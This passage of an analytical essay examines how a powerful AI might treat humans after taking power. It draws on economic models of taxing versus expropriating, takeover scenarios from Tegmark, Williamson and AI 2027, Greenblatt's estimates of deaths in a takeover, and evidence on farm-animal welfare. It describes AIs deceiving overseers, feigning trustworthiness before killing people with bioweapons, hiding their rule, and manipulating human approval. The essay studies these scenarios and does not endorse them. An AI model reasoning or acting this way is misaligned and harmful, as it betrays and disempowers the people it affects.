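The lifespan argument concerns whether the AI will be there to collect next year's tax, but the AI's choice also depends on whether people will still have anything worth taxing. Suppose the AI's own δ is 0.99, but each year there is a 40 percent chance that machines replace human miners. The AI can then expect only 60 percent of next year's tax, so its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59. This is below the 0.67 threshold, so the AI steals. The break-even chance of replacement in this example is about 33 percent a year.

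Olson's subjects had reason to wish their king a long life, whereas these people need to remain useful for a long time. The AI has some control over how long they do, because wanting cheap zinc gives it a reason to develop the machines that would replace them. If it knew the date of replacement, it could tax them until the final year and then take everything. People who expected this would stop producing a surplus in that year, which would give the AI a reason to take everything a year earlier. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

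Patience also depends on what else the AI could do with the zinc. If its resources double each year, a unit it has now becomes two by next year, so a unit that arrives next year is worth only half a unit today. An immortal AI with no preference for the present would then have a δ of 0.5, and would steal. In the example, any growth rate above 50 percent a year would lead it to do so. Growth in human output raises δ, but only to 0.515 if people produce 3 percent more each year. No AI's resources can double forever, and it would become more patient as its growth slowed. By then it might already have taken everything, so the early years of rapid growth would be the most dangerous for people.

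The AI's power over people matters too. In the model, s is small mainly because people who have lost everything no longer want to work. An AI that could force them to work, or change what they want, would not need to leave them an incentive. If it could extract 30 a year after the theft instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.86. If it could extract 40 or more, taxing would not be worthwhile at any δ below 1, and even a perfectly patient AI would gain nothing by taxing instead of stealing. Thompson notes that theft might also destroy people's capacity to work, but an owner who fed and equipped them could prevent that. Fenoaltea found that masters relied on rewards where a job needed care, because fear produces resentful workers. An AI that could remove the resentment directly might not need rewards for those jobs either.

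The model also doesn't guarantee people any standard of living beyond what keeps them producing. The condition for taxing includes only the AI's gains, and Thompson's only requirement about people's losses is that they lose less from taxation than from theft. Suppose people produce 100 and the AI takes 40. The remaining 60 is comfortable if they need 20 to survive and barely enough if they need 58, but the AI taxes them in either case. Thompson takes T as given, whereas McGuire and Olson's ruler chooses the rate that raises the most revenue, so there is no reason to expect the AI to leave people more than that rate allows.

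Thompson argues that an encompassing interest and a long time horizon limit how bad things can get. They limit how much a patient AI takes from people whose willing effort it needs, but not how it treats those people in ways that don't affect its revenue.

### Whether people would be the best source of anything

All of this assumes that the AI wants something that people are good at supplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute this in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would have to care about people to keep them alive and well. Their deliberately neutral example is an AI that loves symmetry. It would have little reason to keep people, even though they are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, because it could rearrange the same atoms into more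 symmetrical objects, or into factories that make such objects faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the sake of argument, that only human beings satisfy the AI's peculiar idea of symmetry. The people alive today would still not be the most symmetrical people possible, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer improved ones. Letting them run around would not be the most efficient way to keep them either, so they would probably end up in farms.

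They compare people to laying hens. People have no more efficient way of making eggs than to have hens lay them, so hens are in the position Thompson hopes people will occupy. Factory farms, whose executives care mainly about the number of eggs, keep the hens in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Breeders have also changed the birds, and some meat chickens now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Even cattle farmers who know their animals better decide which of them may mate, because breeding affects future profits.

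Yudkowsky and Soares explain that hens get some relief because some people dislike how farms treat chickens and pressure the farms to change. These people have power and care about the chickens themselves, which is a different motive from wanting cheap eggs. An AI could have a similar concern for people, but that concern would not come from a love of symmetry, truth or beauty.

Part of this objection is compatible with Thompson's model. Thompson expects any AI to economize, whatever its final goal, so an AI that looks for the cheapest source of zinc will also look for the cheapest way to keep miners. The farmed humans are in much the same position as the people in the previous section whose owner could breed more of them and gave them the level of care that produced the most output per unit of spending. Thompson and his critics therefore disagree about whether a profit-seeking AI would need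 people, but not necessarily about how it would treat them if it did.

The claim that people are "almost never" the best means to an end is strongest for an AI that has had time to build anything it wants. An AI that still relied on human factories and power stations might need fewer resources to use the existing population than to build a replacement. It would then have a reason to keep people, but only until it could replace them.

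### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

In a footnote, Thompson gives a reason why a superintelligence would want zinc mined by people. Even if the AI were better at mining, its processing power might be worth more if used for nanomachines or interstellar engineering. People have less valuable things to do, so the AI gains by leaving the mining to them. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo.

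In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with an example before criticizing its use here. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

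The example assumes that the workers of both countries will continue to exist whatever they produce, but an owner has to pay for their upkeep. Suppose a miner's work is worth 5 a year to the AI, including the processing time it saves, and machines could produce 8 a year with the land, energy and materials that keep him alive. The AI then loses 3 for every year it keeps him. Mining may still be the job at which he has a comparative advantage, but that only determines which job he should do if the AI keeps him. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work of many was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

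Yudkowsky makes the same point with sunlight. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and he compares asking an AI to leave that light alone to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could keep their sunlight through trade only if they produced more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they did.

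The amount is tiny, and by Yudkowsky's own figures, merely keeping people alive would take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. Whether an AI with even a slight concern for people would provide that power is a separate dispute about its values. An AI that wanted only profit would not provide it just because it could.

People who defend comparative advantage in debates about AI and jobs often accept this limit. *AGI will not make labor worthless* agrees that the principle guarantees people work but not that the work will feed them. It expects people to do better than horses because they are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can specialize and trade with it. But it also relies on human owners of AI spending their gains on things that other people can make, and an AI ruler would remove that source of demand. *On comparative advantage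 and AGI* similarly notes that the market price of labour may not cover people's needs. According to Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, the principle does not settle how the two sides divide the gains from trade.

An AI with overwhelming power may not need to trade at all. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, you don't need to pay people if you can force them to produce or take their resources. Thompson's monopolist already behaves this way, taxing people and giving them nothing in return. Comparative advantage therefore supports only the claim that such an AI would have something to tax. Even that claim holds only if the AI's processing power is scarce, and a superintelligence might be able to build simple mining machines that use very little of it.

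Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through side effects such as pollution. People might bribe it to pollute less, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. It is hard to see what they could offer, though, because the AI has no use for anything they own or make.

### What people have gained from being needed

The same concern arises about human governments, even if no AI seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that states have served their people largely because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. States invested in public education and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Elections are the visible way people influence the state, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's need for its people may matter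 more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Their closest example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing everyone else, and citizens who pay no tax have less influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect on a larger scale. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Citizens might at first see less crime, less corruption and better public services. In the extreme case, systems that people neither understand nor influence would feed and house them like cattle on an industrial farm.

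Redistribution may not solve the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone, people get an income but lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. The state also gains power over them, because it can threaten to stop the payments.

The history supports a weaker claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues make. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. Need does not always produce rights either. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account of eastern Europe after the Black Death, landlords who were short of workers used more force. The states that extended rights needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers who could withhold their cooperation. The benefit of being needed therefore depended on being able to refuse, and people under Thompson's monopolist cannot refuse.

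### When dependence favours kindness

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from this idea and models when dependence would favour kindness. The AIs in the model need not reason about people. Those whose behaviour helps them multiply become more common through natural selection.

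The AIs belong to lineages, each consisting of copies that share the same design and infrastructure. In each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, a copy can either help people or look after itself. A copy that helps gives up a fraction c of the resources it would otherwise use to multiply. With probability p, a shock such as a failure of shared hardware hits the whole lineage at once. The copies then need to be restored, and people restore a helpful copy with probability q and a selfish one with probability 1 − q. The lineage may also have some ability to restore itself, and k is that ability divided by people's ability to restore it.

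Lo and Zhao calculate the share of helpful behaviour, f, that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run. If people offer restoration after shocks but no rewards in ordinary times, and if q is above ½, then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2q − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2q − 1).

(A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.) The term p/c is the value of helping people as insurance, which is high when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. Selection subtracts the next term because people mistakenly restore selfish copies, and the last because the lineage can restore itself.

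If shocks occur in 2 percent of generations and helping costs 10 percent of a copy's resources, the formula gives these shares of helpful behaviour:

| How often people judge a copy correctly (q) | AI cannot restore itself (k = 0) | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when the AIs depend on people completely and people never make a mistake, only a fifth of the AIs' behaviour is helpful. Once an AI has about a fifth of people's restoring ability, it has no reason to help them. Rewards in ordinary times can produce much more help. If people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's normal yield makes up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection then favours AIs that always help.

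If people restore all copies equally, selection favours AIs that don't help, however much the AIs depend on people. A healthier human population is useful to every lineage, including those that did nothing for it, so a lineage that helps makes a sacrifice while its rivals share the benefit. Thompson's monopolist does not have this problem because it has no rivals. Competition therefore protects people in Thompson's model, because they can move their zinc away from the worst ruler, but harms them in Lo and Zhao's unless they can tell helpful AIs from selfish ones and treat them differently.

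Dependence can also disappear as the AIs evolve. A lineage that can invest in repairing itself switches abruptly from helping people to self-repair once that protects it more than spending the same resources on help would. Growth alone can have a similar effect, because a fixed amount of human help must be spread over more copies. People may also gradually stop checking how AIs behave, because checking takes effort and those who don't do it still benefit when others do.

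Lo and Zhao also find that some help may not be enough. In one set of 1,000 simulations, the AIs could restore themselves, and the help people could offer rose and fell with the human population. The runs differed only in when the shocks occurred, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent of them. If the AIs cannot restore themselves at all, then under the model's assumptions they cannot drive the human population to zero, even if they help too little for it to grow steadily. As people become fewer, shocks destroy more of the AIs, and the AIs do less harm.

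Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet reliably estimate the size of the shocks or the accuracy of human judgement. The model also measures the benefit to people by human population growth. By that measure, an AI that bred people in large numbers would count as helpful, whatever their lives were like.

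## Scenarios in which an AI keeps people alive and powerless

The economic models assume that an AI has some use for people, such as mining zinc or restoring damaged copies, and predict how well it would treat them. Scenario writers often start with an AI that doesn't need people. *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), describes twelve possible futures, and in several of them an AI keeps people because it likes having them or wants them to be happy. In an early example, Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines care for people by forbidding them to take risks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story, and in one of its two endings the AI keeps creatures that it has engineered to approve of what it does.

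In these scenarios, the AI's stake is usually in satisfying a preference or an instruction, so what people receive depends on exactly what the AI wants.

| Scenario | What the AI gets from people | What it provides | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper (Tegmark) | Something interesting to watch | Food, safety, some stimulation | Fulfilment that adds nothing to the display |
| Benevolent dictator (Tegmark) | People who flourish, by its own definition | Comfort and a choice of ways to live | Any part in making the basic rules |
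| Protector god (Tegmark) | People who are happy and feel in control | Hidden help | The knowledge that it rules them |
| Humanoids (Williamson) | Fulfilment of an instruction to protect | Safety and service | Risk, and most activity |
| Approving creatures (*AI 2027*) | Approval | Something to approve of | The existence of actual humans |

### People as a curiosity

Tegmark's zookeeper AI keeps people for much the same reason that we keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums: they are an entertaining curiosity, and keeping them takes few resources. It may want only a minimal breeding population. Tegmark points out that people design zoos to please visitors rather than pandas, so he expects human lives in the AI's zoo to be less fulfilling than they could be. The keeper would have a reason to help someone who paced all day, who might make a poor exhibit, but a quietly unhappy person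 might look much the same as a contented one and so might not get help.

Tegmark also describes a zoo that results from a well-meant instruction. Developers design a friendly AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It confines them to a "happiness factory", where they stay healthy and use virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes. About eight billion people are alive, so the instruction would guarantee protection for only about one in eight of them.

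People who are useless to a ruler can end up in something less like a zoo. Tegmark recounts Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which AI makes most Americans unemployable and they live out their lives in robot-run housing projects. They have food, health and safety, but their housing is cramped and placed where the rich never need to see them. Medication in the water prevents them from having children. Tegmark compares them to farm animals, but farmers usually want their animals to breed. The owners in *Manna* benefit if these people die out, and look after them until they do.

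### Rulers that want people to be happy

The benevolent dictator has a much better goal, human flourishing, which it defines subtly enough to rule out putting everyone on a morphine drip. It has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors devoted to learning, art, parties, religion, wilderness and so on. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from that sector. The AI teaches every child that other sectors exist.

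Everyone also wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or kill them. Most people think the arrangement is good. But Tegmark adds that some want more freedom to shape their society and don't say so, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. High approval in an opinion poll would therefore be weak evidence of endorsement, since some people would approve out of fear. Freedom of movement restrained Thompson's rival AIs, but it doesn't restrain this dictator, because people can only move between its own sectors and it loses nothing when they do.

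Some of the discontent has causes other than fear. People can do science, but the AI already knows the answers, and they can invent things, but the AI would have given them those things if they had asked. Many find their lives pleasant but meaningless. An AI that cared about flourishing would have a reason to address this, and the protector god scenario describes one attempt.

In one of Tegmark's scenarios, an AI tries to make people happy while letting them feel that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could stop an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, and suggest new technologies to people in their sleep. To stay hidden, it has to allow some suffering that it could prevent, just as the British codebreakers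 at Bletchley Park let some German submarine attacks go ahead to avoid revealing what they knew. It may also hold back human technology so that nobody can detect it.

People under the protector god could have elections, parliaments and laboratories, and would probably say in a survey that they had a lot of autonomy. They mostly make their own decisions, but only because the AI lets them. The AI gives them a feeling of control because it makes them happier, and a convincing imitation of control does this as well as real control would. People cannot endorse the arrangement, even if they enjoy it, because they do not know it exists.

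Tegmark's gatekeeper is an AI whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, with as little interference as possible. It might erase a researcher's memories to do so, but it would not step in to prevent great suffering or even human extinction. People govern themselves in everything else. An AI with overwhelming power can therefore leave people a good deal of autonomy if it has no goal of looking after them.

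### Care that forbids risk

Williamson's machines are sleek black humanoids with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive in an ordinary town, offer their services free, and gradually take over every activity that might hurt someone, including cooking and driving. The main character, Underhill, sells less capable robots and soon loses his business. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the humanoids.

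Sledge, who invented the humanoids, built them to end war. He tries to stop them and fails, and they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and believes his memory of inventing them was a delusion. Underhill then takes care to assure the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. At the end of the story, he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

The humanoids do not exploit anyone, and most of their prohibitions would be defensible individually. Cooking, for example, does cause burns. But their directive requires them to prevent harm even when people would accept some harm in order to do something they value. The humanoids also treat unhappiness as an injury that surgery can repair, so they regard complaining about them as a symptom. The story would be very different if they had to protect people only from risks those people had not chosen, although someone would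 still have to decide what counted as a free choice.

### Creatures made to approve

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people live comfortably for a while and then die. By late 2029, a superintelligence called Consensus-1, which inherits its goals from Agent-4 and other earlier systems, runs most of the economy. Most diseases are curable, poverty has ended, and people without work receive a luxurious income and extraordinary entertainment. Leaders still appear to lead. People trust the AI more with each week that it doesn't betray them, but it is waiting to turn on them until it is nearly certain to succeed. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories, kills them with biological weapons, and uses drones to find the few survivors.

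The AI later bioengineers the approving creatures, which are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices, watch readouts of the AI's progress and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Humanity itself survives only as stored genomes and brain scans.

*AI 2027* does not explain where this taste for approval came from, but the AI's training is a likely source. In the story, developers reward earlier systems for work that looks good to human overseers. An AI could come to want approval without wanting the overseers, who are hard to please. The creatures give approval more reliably. They may even be happy, but their maker has removed their capacity to object, so their enthusiasm is entirely the kind of manufactured approval that Bernard Williams's principle rules out.

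One reader objected that an AI with such a drive could have disempowered the people it already had instead of making new ones. The scenario's writers replied that they were very uncertain about the AI's goals and thought it quite plausible that it would keep almost everyone alive, perhaps in decent but strange and powerless lives. So the story supports the conditional claim that if an AI wants only something people produce, such as approval, and can get a better version elsewhere, that desire will not protect people.

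The probability of the ending is much harder to estimate. Tegmark chose his scenarios to cover a wide range, so counting them doesn't show how likely they are. *AI 2027* is a serious attempt at prediction, but every added detail makes a story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance of happening. The ending may be more likely than that, because other sequences can lead to it.

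### The price of keeping everyone alive

In September 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if AIs with goals their developers never intended seized effectively all power. He expected about half of the people alive at the time to die. This figure combines about a 25 percent chance that everyone dies with an average of about 35 percent of people dying in the other 75 percent of cases (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5). He called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as a summary of his judgement.

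Greenblatt agrees that AIs with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing all of them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. He argues that a very weak reason might be enough to prevent this, because keeping people alive would take such a small share of the AIs' resources. Rounding people up and housing them in shelters would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, a delay would put some distant galaxies out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads, which are software copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

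He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8). Such a motive would protect people from the factories but not from the takeover itself. If killing many people made victory more certain, a slight preference for keeping them alive would hardly affect the AIs' decision.

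One critic replied that an AI would weigh the amount it gives up, which could be very large even if it is only a billionth of the AI's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as 1,000 stars. If it expected to own a single galaxy of 100 billion stars, a billionth of its resources would be 100 stars, and it would give them up to keep people alive. If it expected to own four billion galaxies, the same share would be 400 billion stars, and it would let people die.

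Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small fraction of its resources however much it has. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The fact that keeping people alive takes few resources therefore protects them much less than it first appears to. It would protect them under an AI that sets aside a share for them or respects them too much to trade their lives for stars, but not under one that simply adds up the value of everything it could build.

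Greenblatt gives slightly more weight to trade than to kindness as a reason an AI would keep people alive. The AI might meet aliens who cared about human survival and would offer something in return, or it might expect some kind of reward from civilizations it could never contact. It would then be keeping people as goods to trade, and their treatment would depend on what the trading partner wanted. That might be living people with good lives, or only a record of humanity stored in files.

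### Which people a weak preference would favour

Nate Soares replied that he and Greenblatt seemed to agree on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave people in something like a zoo. He doubted the rest of Greenblatt's argument. He argued that a weak preference about people would probably be distorted, and that the people alive today would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. If they were, the result would probably be unpleasant for them. He and Yudkowsky had made the same objection using the example of a symmetry-loving AI, and here he applied it to an AI that cares about people a little.

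A reader of the exchange argued that if an AI acts on its small motives, many of them will concern the Earth, and most of those will not favour its inhabitants. The AI might slightly want the planet to be beautiful or law-abiding, or to contain plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Each of these motives could lead it to remake the Earth, which, like preserving it, would take a trivial amount of its resources.

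Soares was also sceptical that aliens would buy copies of people, which he considered a rather specific outcome. Most versions of it would involve something most people would call death. He asked what we should say about someone whose copies the AI sold several times, or who first woke up in an alien zoo billions of years later.

Greenblatt's definition of death addresses part of this concern. He counts people as dead if the AI rewires their brains to make them highly approving of it, or uploads them against their will in a way they would still object to on reflection. His survival estimate therefore excludes anything like the creatures in *AI 2027*. But it includes people whose lives are miserable and people living in shelters after the AI has boiled away the oceans.

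The two men disagree mainly about what the AI would care about. If it likes people as a kind of object, it will usually be able to design a better specimen, so its preference would put the current population at risk. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that gives some weight to what existing intelligent beings want. Redesigned humans could not satisfy that preference, because it concerns the wishes of people who already exist. He thinks it is fairly natural for an AI to acquire this preference, since many humans have it. Critics answered that humans are only one example, and that developers who could count on getting such an AI would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

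### From survival to a good life

An AI that used a billionth of its resources to keep people alive could make them comfortable with very little more. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay published by September 2025, uses this to argue that good but powerless lives are a likely outcome. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of the processes used to extract something valuable from them. A superintelligence at the height of its abilities would have nothing to extract from people, so if it kept them at all, it would have no reason to accept their suffering.

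The argument depends on the AI having a little goodwill, which it might pick up from human writing or from partly successful efforts to give it good values. Similarly, people would probably not let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with almost no effort.

The powerlessness that *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts is also milder than life under the humanoids. People might make their own decisions without coercion, much as we do within the laws of physics. But they would lose almost all the matter and energy in the reachable universe, and no individual could ever grow to match the strongest AIs.

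Readers raised two objections. One is that people have often treated indigenous peoples and endangered species badly, even when kindness would have taken little effort, so an AI trained on human writing might do no better. The other is that the outcome seems to need a precise amount of goodwill, since slightly less would mean extinction and slightly more would mean sharing power. The second objection is weaker than it looks. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and giving them real influence would take something like a tenth, then a wide range of goodwill would lead to this outcome.

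People can be free from exploitation and still not have good lives. Williamson's humanoids, for example, take nothing from anyone. In the economic models, cost set an upper limit on an owner's care and profit set a minimum. Both limits disappear when comfort costs almost nothing and people produce nothing useful, so the AI would have no financial reason to deprive people or to avoid depriving them.

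Some writing from 2026 suggests that morality could supply the missing reason. Van Belle proposes that a superintelligence might treat people as it hopes its own, more capable successors will treat it, and is highly confident in this principle. Another suggested principle is caution, which would lead the AI to protect beings that might be able to suffer. These are reasons to treat people decently, but not as equals. Van Belle is equally confident that the AI would put its own needs first and give fewer rights and resources to beings it considered less sentient. He has little confidence that it would feel it owed its creators anything.

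The appeal to successors works only if the AI expects to have some. A ruler that banned rival superintelligences, as the benevolent dictator does, and never replaced itself would have no successor to set an example for. An AI that did expect a successor would also have to consider whether it would want to be kept comfortable but powerless itself.

A parable by Conitzer, in a chapter of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests how even a dependable custodian might fail. Humans take the AI's role and look after ants. The narrator helps spear an anteater, feels deeply satisfied and goes back to the colonies. Later the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans do not know whether or how to respond, so they keep supporting the surviving ants. The colonies keep collapsing, but the humans are not especially troubled, because they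 are still doing their tasks well.

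## Evidence from farm and zoo animals

Animals on farms and in zoos depend almost entirely on their keepers, and researchers have measured the results in detail.

### When more output means worse lives

In *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity*, the agricultural economist John McInerney (2002) drew a curve relating an animal's welfare to its productivity. The curve starts with a wild animal that nobody uses. When people domesticate the animal, they feed and shelter it, treat its diseases and keep predators away, so its welfare and output rise together until welfare peaks. After that, a farmer can raise output further only by methods that make the animal's life worse. At the far end of the curve, the strain kills the animal and production collapses.

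McInerney argues that farmers have an economic reason to go past the peak. If nobody valued animal welfare, farmers would operate as close to the collapse as was prudent. The law stops them earlier by forbidding whatever society regards as cruelty, and most farmers and consumers would choose a point between the legal minimum and the peak. McInerney also argues that each gain in output reduces welfare by more than the one before. Farmers who eased only the most intensive practices would therefore improve the animals' lives considerably while losing little output.

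The curve is a conceptual model, and attempts to find it on real farms have had mixed results. *The Relationship between Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability* surveyed Chinese egg farms and found only a weak version of it, although an earlier study of Danish pig farms had found a clearer one. According to *The Supply Chain's Role in Improving Animal Welfare*, higher standards raised farmers' net costs in every sector examined except dairy. At least in some countries, the typical dairy farm could have treated its cows better while cutting its costs. A superintelligent keeper would probably have found such opportunities already, so any further improvement in welfare would reduce its output.

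McInerney's curve also shows animal welfare as people perceive it. He describes it as a subset of human welfare, because an animal's preferences matter in farming only as much as people care about them.

### Chickens that grow too fast to walk well

Over about fifty years, the growth rate of broilers (chickens raised for meat) rose from 25 to 100 grams a day. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) examined how well such birds could walk. Trained vets visited 176 flocks belonging to five companies that together produced more than half of the UK's chicken. They watched about 51,000 birds shortly before slaughter and scored each one from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand).

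In the survey, 27.6 percent of birds scored 3 or higher, a level at which studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain. About 3.3 percent could hardly walk, even though the farms had a policy of culling severely lame birds. The main risk factors for poor walking were linked to fast growth. Birds walked better in flocks that had more hours of darkness, when chickens eat less, and in flocks whose feed pellets were dusty or broken. Knowles and colleagues expected most remedies to reduce growth and production as well.

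Management also affected lameness. At the first visit, 8.5 percent of one company's birds walked poorly, compared with 23 to 30 percent at the other four, so some of the lameness was avoidable even in fast-growing birds.

*Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare* (Rayner, Newberry and colleagues, 2020) compared three breeds of broiler chicken on a working farm. The researchers raised four batches of birds under each set of conditions.

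| Breed and planned density | Age at slaughter | Growth per day | Birds walking poorly | Deaths before slaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing breed A, 30 kg/m² | 49 days | 44 g | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Slow-growing breed B, 30 kg/m² | 45 days | 47 g | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Slow-growing breed B, 34 kg/m² | 45 days | 47 g | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Fast-growing breed C, 34 kg/m² | 35 days | 58 g | 16.3% | 6.2% |

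(The death rate for breed A leaves out one batch that lost many chicks in the first week. With that batch included, it is 4.0 percent.)

Slightly more crowding made little difference to breed B, but the fast-growing birds did much worse than slow-growing birds at the same planned density. The fast-growing birds also played and scratched the ground less. Near the end of their lives, they were using none of their bales, while the slow-growing birds were using most of theirs.

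A 2026 Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. But it examined birds that had died or that farmers had killed on the farm, so it could not show how many lame birds survived until slaughter.

### Broken bones in laying hens

Most laying hens in some countries have a broken breastbone, or keel, by the end of the laying period. Thøfner, Dahl and Christensen (2021), in *Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens*, examined 4,794 birds from 40 flocks after the farms had killed them then. About 86 percent of the hens had at least one keel fracture, while none of the 38 males had any.

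Eusemann, Patt and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage*, tested whether laying eggs contributes to this damage. They studied 200 hens from two related lines, one laying about 320 eggs a year and the other about 200. They gave some of the hens a hormone implant that stopped them laying, and it reduced the risk of a fracture by 80 percent. Hens from the more productive line had a 66 percent higher risk. One likely reason is that a hen takes some of the calcium for eggshells from her own skeleton.

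High output cannot be the whole explanation. A 2025 study of the Ixworth, a British breed kept for both meat and eggs, found fractures in 69 percent of hens (*Beyond productivity*). Housing may also matter. *Radiographic examination of keel bone damage in living laying hens* cites a UK field study of 67 flocks that found damaged keels in 36 percent of hens in furnished cages and 86 percent in free-range houses with raised perches. The Danish study found no such difference once it allowed for variation between flocks. If the UK pattern is right, hens with more freedom to move also had more keel damage, so improving one part of an animal's life can make another worse.

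An egg count would give a farmer little warning of keel fractures. Most of them develop before a hen is about 54 weeks old, yet in the Danish flocks with records for week 70, the hens were still laying an average of 88 eggs a day for every 100 hens.

### Milk, disease and early death

In many countries, the average dairy cow's milk yield more than doubled in 40 years. Oltenacu and Broom (2010) explain in *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* that a high-yielding cow cannot eat enough in the first third of the milking period to replace the energy that goes into her milk. She makes up the difference from her own fat and sometimes her muscle, which leaves fewer resources for fertility and resistance to disease.

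Oltenacu and Broom cite a review of 14 genetic studies that supports this. It reported genetic correlations with milk yield of 0.15 to 0.68 for mastitis, a painful udder infection, and 0.24 to 0.48 for lameness. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genes influence two traits, so the positive figures mean that breeding for milk alone tends to produce cows more prone to both conditions.

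A herd at the University of Minnesota provides a more direct comparison. Since 1964 the university has kept one group of Holstein cows without selecting for anything, alongside another that it breeds for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected group and followed the national trend in the selected group. Between 1964 and 2004, the average American Holstein's yearly yield rose by 79 percent, and cows came to need about 30 days longer to conceive. The selected cows also had higher veterinary costs. Because both groups live under the same management, feed and housing cannot explain these differences.

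A dairy cow can live for about 20 years. In *Keeping Dairy Cows for Longer*, Dallago, Wade and colleagues (2021) estimated that the time cows stay in the herd after their first calf had fallen in six of ten major milk-producing countries. In the United States it had not changed, at a little over three years. It had risen only in New Zealand, where most cows graze outdoors and give less than half as much milk as Canadian cows.

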